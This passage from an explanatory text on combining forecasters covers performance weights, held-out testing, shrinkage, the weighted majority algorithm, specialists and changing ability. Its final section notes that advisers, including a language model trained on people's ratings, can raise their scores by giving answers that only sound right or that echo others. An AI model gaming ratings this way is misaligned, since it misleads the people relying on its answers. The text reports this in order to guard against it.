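| Middle model | 45.4% | 67.6% |
| Worst model | 24.4% | 64.4% |
| Equal votes | 63.0% | 72.0% |
| Weights from known answers | 73.0% | 72.2% |
| Weights without known answers | 72.3% | 70.7% |

The accuracies largely support the explanation. With four options, the log-odds weights of Rozza's three best models add up to 5.77, and those of the other six add up to 3.37. So the best three can outvote the other six combined, which they couldn't do with equal votes.

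Kohli's judges were too similar in accuracy for a smaller group to outvote a larger one. The accuracies of the four best add up to 2.78, and those of the five worst to 3.30, so any five judges outvote any four. The larger group also wins every other split, so the weights can only break ties. There were 11 ties in 1,000 questions, and weighting raised the number of right answers by two. Log-odds weights would also have affected only the ties.

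Kohli's other three tests are harder to explain, because the paper gives each judge's accuracy only for the main test. On the second set of sentence pairs, the best judge was 6.5 points ahead of the majority, which suggests larger differences in skill, yet weighting gained nothing. This is partly because Kohli used accuracies as weights instead of log-odds. Four judges can outvote five under such weights only if they are at least 25% more accurate on average, for example 95% against 76%.

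Dawid-Skene weights can differ more than that, but they changed the result by only −1.3 to +0.8 points across Kohli's four tests. Shared mistakes probably account for much of the remaining failure, although Rozza's models shared mistakes too.

In both experiments, the weighted vote never clearly beat the best single model when each model gave one answer. An assessor should therefore compare the weighted vote with that model as well as with equal votes.

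### Running the test

A fair test needs questions that nobody has used to choose anything. The grower could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside about a third of the past forecasts before looking at any scores. Keep related nights together, such as all those in one cold spell, so that the same event doesn't help both to set the weights and to test them.
2. Use the remaining forecasts to estimate the weights, set any cutoff and choose the best single adviser.
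3. Compare the weighted vote, the equal vote and that adviser on the forecasts she set aside, using a score she chose beforehand.
4. Once she has picked a method, recalculate its weights from all the forecasts.

She has to choose the best adviser in step 2, because choosing whoever did best on the final questions would give that adviser credit for luck.

For yes-or-no forecasts, only the nights when the two methods disagree affect the comparison. Suppose she sets aside 200 nights, and the weighted and equal votes differ on ten of them. If the weighted vote is right on eight of the ten, it gains three percentage points overall. Luck alone would give it eight or more about 5% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that weighting helps, though it rests on only ten nights. If the two votes almost never differ, she can count everyone equally and save herself the work of weighting.

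People who use the Classical Model usually agree in advance to adopt whichever combination scores best on the seeds. Agreeing in advance prevents them from choosing the answer they like, but the comparison is in-sample, which favours performance weights. Colson and Cooke suggest that if those weights win in-sample but lose out-of-sample, analysts might use equal weights.

### Moving the weights toward equality

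The grower doesn't have to choose between her estimated weights and equal ones. She can keep a share λ of the distance from equality:

final weight = λ × estimated weight + (1 − λ) × equal weight.

Statisticians call this shrinkage. If *d* is the distance between the best weight and the equal weight, and *v* is the expected squared error of the estimated weight, the best share is approximately

λ = d² / (d² + v).

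For the advisers who miss by 1 °C and 1.2 °C, ten nights of records justify moving only 27% of the way from equal weights to the weights calculated from those records. This lowers the typical error from 0.80 °C with the calculated weights to just under 0.78 °C, slightly better than with equal weights. If the weaker adviser misses by 2 °C, the move should be about 88% of the way.

In practice she doesn't know *d*, but she can again split the forecasts she uses to set the weights, and try several values of λ on them. For votes, it is simpler to shrink the accuracies before converting them into log-odds. If an adviser was right ten times out of ten, adding the twelve imaginary forecasts from the frost-hollow example lowers his accuracy to 19/22, or 86%, and gives him a weight of 1.85.

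### Leaving a disagreement open

Sometimes the test won't show which weights are better, even though the choice affects the decision. Suppose equal weights give a 45% chance of frost and performance weights give 60%. The heaters cost $1,000 to run, and a frost without them would do $2,000 of damage, so the grower should run them if the chance of frost is above 50%. She would therefore run them if she used performance weights, but not if she used equal weights.

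A reliable reading at midnight would let her pay for heating only if frost is coming. That would save her an average of $450 if the true chance is 45%, and $400 if it is 60%. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $400 for it, whichever weights are right. If no reading is available, either decision is reasonable, since the wrong one costs her at most $200 on average.

With $50,000 of damage at stake, running the heaters is the better decision under either set of weights, so she doesn't need to choose between them. She can also leave a disagreement open when no decision depends on it yet. In that case, it is better to record both forecasts and the reasons for them than to publish only an average, because an average of 50% could come from two advisers who are both unsure or from two who are confident of opposite answers.

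### Updating the weights after every answer

The weights described so far come from a fixed record. The weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994, instead adjusts them after each question. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1. Each night, the grower follows the side with more total weight and afterwards halves the weight of every adviser who was wrong.

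| Night | Dan | Eve | Finn | Weights that night | Her forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frost | No frost | No frost | 1, 1, 1 | No frost | Frost |
| 2 | No frost | Frost | No frost | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | No frost | No frost |
| 3 | Frost | No frost | No frost | 1, 1/4, 1/2 | Frost | Frost |
| 4 | No frost | Frost | Frost | 1, 1/8, 1/4 | No frost | Frost |
| 5 | No frost | Frost | No frost | 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 | No frost | No frost |

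By the third night, Dan's vote outweighs the other two combined, so the grower follows him. Dan is right that night and wrong on the fourth. Overall, the grower makes two mistakes and Dan makes one. The grower would also have made two with equal votes, so weighting hasn't improved the decisions yet.

Its attraction is a guarantee that holds for any sequence of nights, even if the advisers copy each other or their abilities change. Suppose there are *N* advisers and the best of them makes *m* mistakes. Whenever the grower is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, and she halves that part. The total therefore falls to three quarters of what it was or less. After *M* mistakes, it is at most N × (3/4)ᴹ. The best adviser still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, which can't be more than the total, so

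M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ N).

If the best of her ten advisers is wrong on 20 of 200 nights, she will make at most 56 mistakes. She can improve this weak guarantee by following one adviser each night, chosen at random with probabilities proportional to the weights, and by using a milder penalty. If she cuts an adviser's weight by a third after each wrong answer, she should expect at most 34 mistakes, provided that the outcomes don't depend on her random choices.

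The guarantee compares her only with the best single adviser. If three independent advisers are right 90%, 80% and 80% of the time, an equal vote will be right 92.8% of the time. But after 100 nights, the best adviser will typically have made ten fewer mistakes than each of the others and have about 1,000 times their weight. The algorithm will then follow the best adviser alone and be right 90% of the time, which is less often than with the equal vote it started with.

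She can fix this by treating the equal vote as a fourth adviser with its own weight, so that the guarantee covers its mistakes too. She could also add the log-odds vote, since each extra entry adds little to the bound.

### Agents who answer only in their own domain

An adviser who forecasts only for frost hollows shouldn't lose influence by staying silent about open fields. In 1997 Yoav Freund, Robert Schapire, Yoram Singer and Manfred Warmuth extended this kind of method to such "specialists". In their version, only the advisers who answer a question can gain or lose weight on it, and their combined weight stays the same.

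Suppose a hollow specialist and an open-field specialist each have a weight of 0.4, and a generalist has 0.2. On a question about a hollow, the open-field specialist doesn't answer, the hollow specialist is right and the generalist is wrong. The grower halves the generalist's weight to 0.1, then multiplies the weights of the two who answered by 1.2 to bring their total back to 0.6. The hollow specialist ends up with 0.48 and the generalist with 0.12, while the open-field specialist keeps 0.4.

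If the advisers give probabilities, she can multiply each weight by the probability the adviser gave to what actually happened, then rescale in the same way. She can score forecasts by the negative logarithm of that probability, so that lower totals are better. With this score, if all *N* advisers start with equal weights, her total on the questions a specialist answered will exceed the specialist's own by at most ln *N*, or 2.3 for ten advisers.

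This also removes one benefit of answering only easy questions. If everyone who answers is right with the same confidence, no weights change. A specialist gains weight only by doing better than others on the same question.

### When ability changes

An adviser may change his methods, and a company may replace the model behind a program without changing the program's name. To make older results count less, the grower can multiply the influence of every past forecast by a number slightly below one each night.

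| Nightly multiplier | Equivalent number of equally weighted nights | Error margin for an 80% accurate adviser (one standard error) | Nights until half the score reflects a new level of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 199 | 2.8 points | 69 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 6.4 points | 14 |

With a shorter memory, the score reflects a change sooner but is noisier, which brings back the problem of badly estimated weights. If she knows when the change happened, she can do better by treating the agent as new from that date, with a starting score between its old accuracy and the group's average.

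Weighted majority adapts slowly after a long run. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and another 70%. After 100 nights, the better one has typically made 20 fewer mistakes and has about a million times the other's weight. If they then swap abilities, the weights take about another 100 nights to become equal. In 1998, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth proposed that each adviser give up a small share of their weight every night for the others to divide. If that share is 1%, the weaker adviser always starts the night with at least 1% of the total weight, and the newly better adviser catches up in roughly 30 nights.

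### Agents who learn to please the scorer

Advisers who know how the grower sets the weights may try to gain influence instead of giving their best forecasts. Some versions of weighted majority reduce an adviser's weight in proportion to the unsquared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. Tim Roughgarden and Okke Schrijvers analysed this problem in 2017. If the grower uses the squared difference instead, advisers maximise their expected weight on the next night by answering honestly.

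A proper score doesn't encourage honest forecasts if only first place counts. Suppose everyone believes that frost is 70% likely. An adviser who says 70% ties with the rest, but one who says 100% beats them all if frost comes, which happens 70% of the time. Precedence creates this incentive because it gives the top-ranked adviser all the influence. Weights that rise smoothly with the score give advisers less reason to exaggerate.

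Scoring by agreement is even easier to exploit. An adviser who can guess what the others will say raises his rating by repeating it, even when he has good evidence that they are wrong. Scoring by approval has a similar weakness, because an answer that only sounds right to the rater scores as well as one that is right. This applies both to a consultant rated by clients and to a language model trained on people's ratings. The grower can limit both problems by checking some answers, chosen at random and without warning, against later outcomes.

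Even then, an adviser could be honest on 99 nights and lie on the one night when he stands to gain from the grower's loss. He would be 99% accurate, and his log-odds weight of 4.60 would outvote five independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If she capped every weight at 2.20, the weight for 90% accuracy, three such advisers could overrule him. The cap would make her forecasts slightly worse if he is honest, so she might apply it only to decisions where a single false answer could ruin her.
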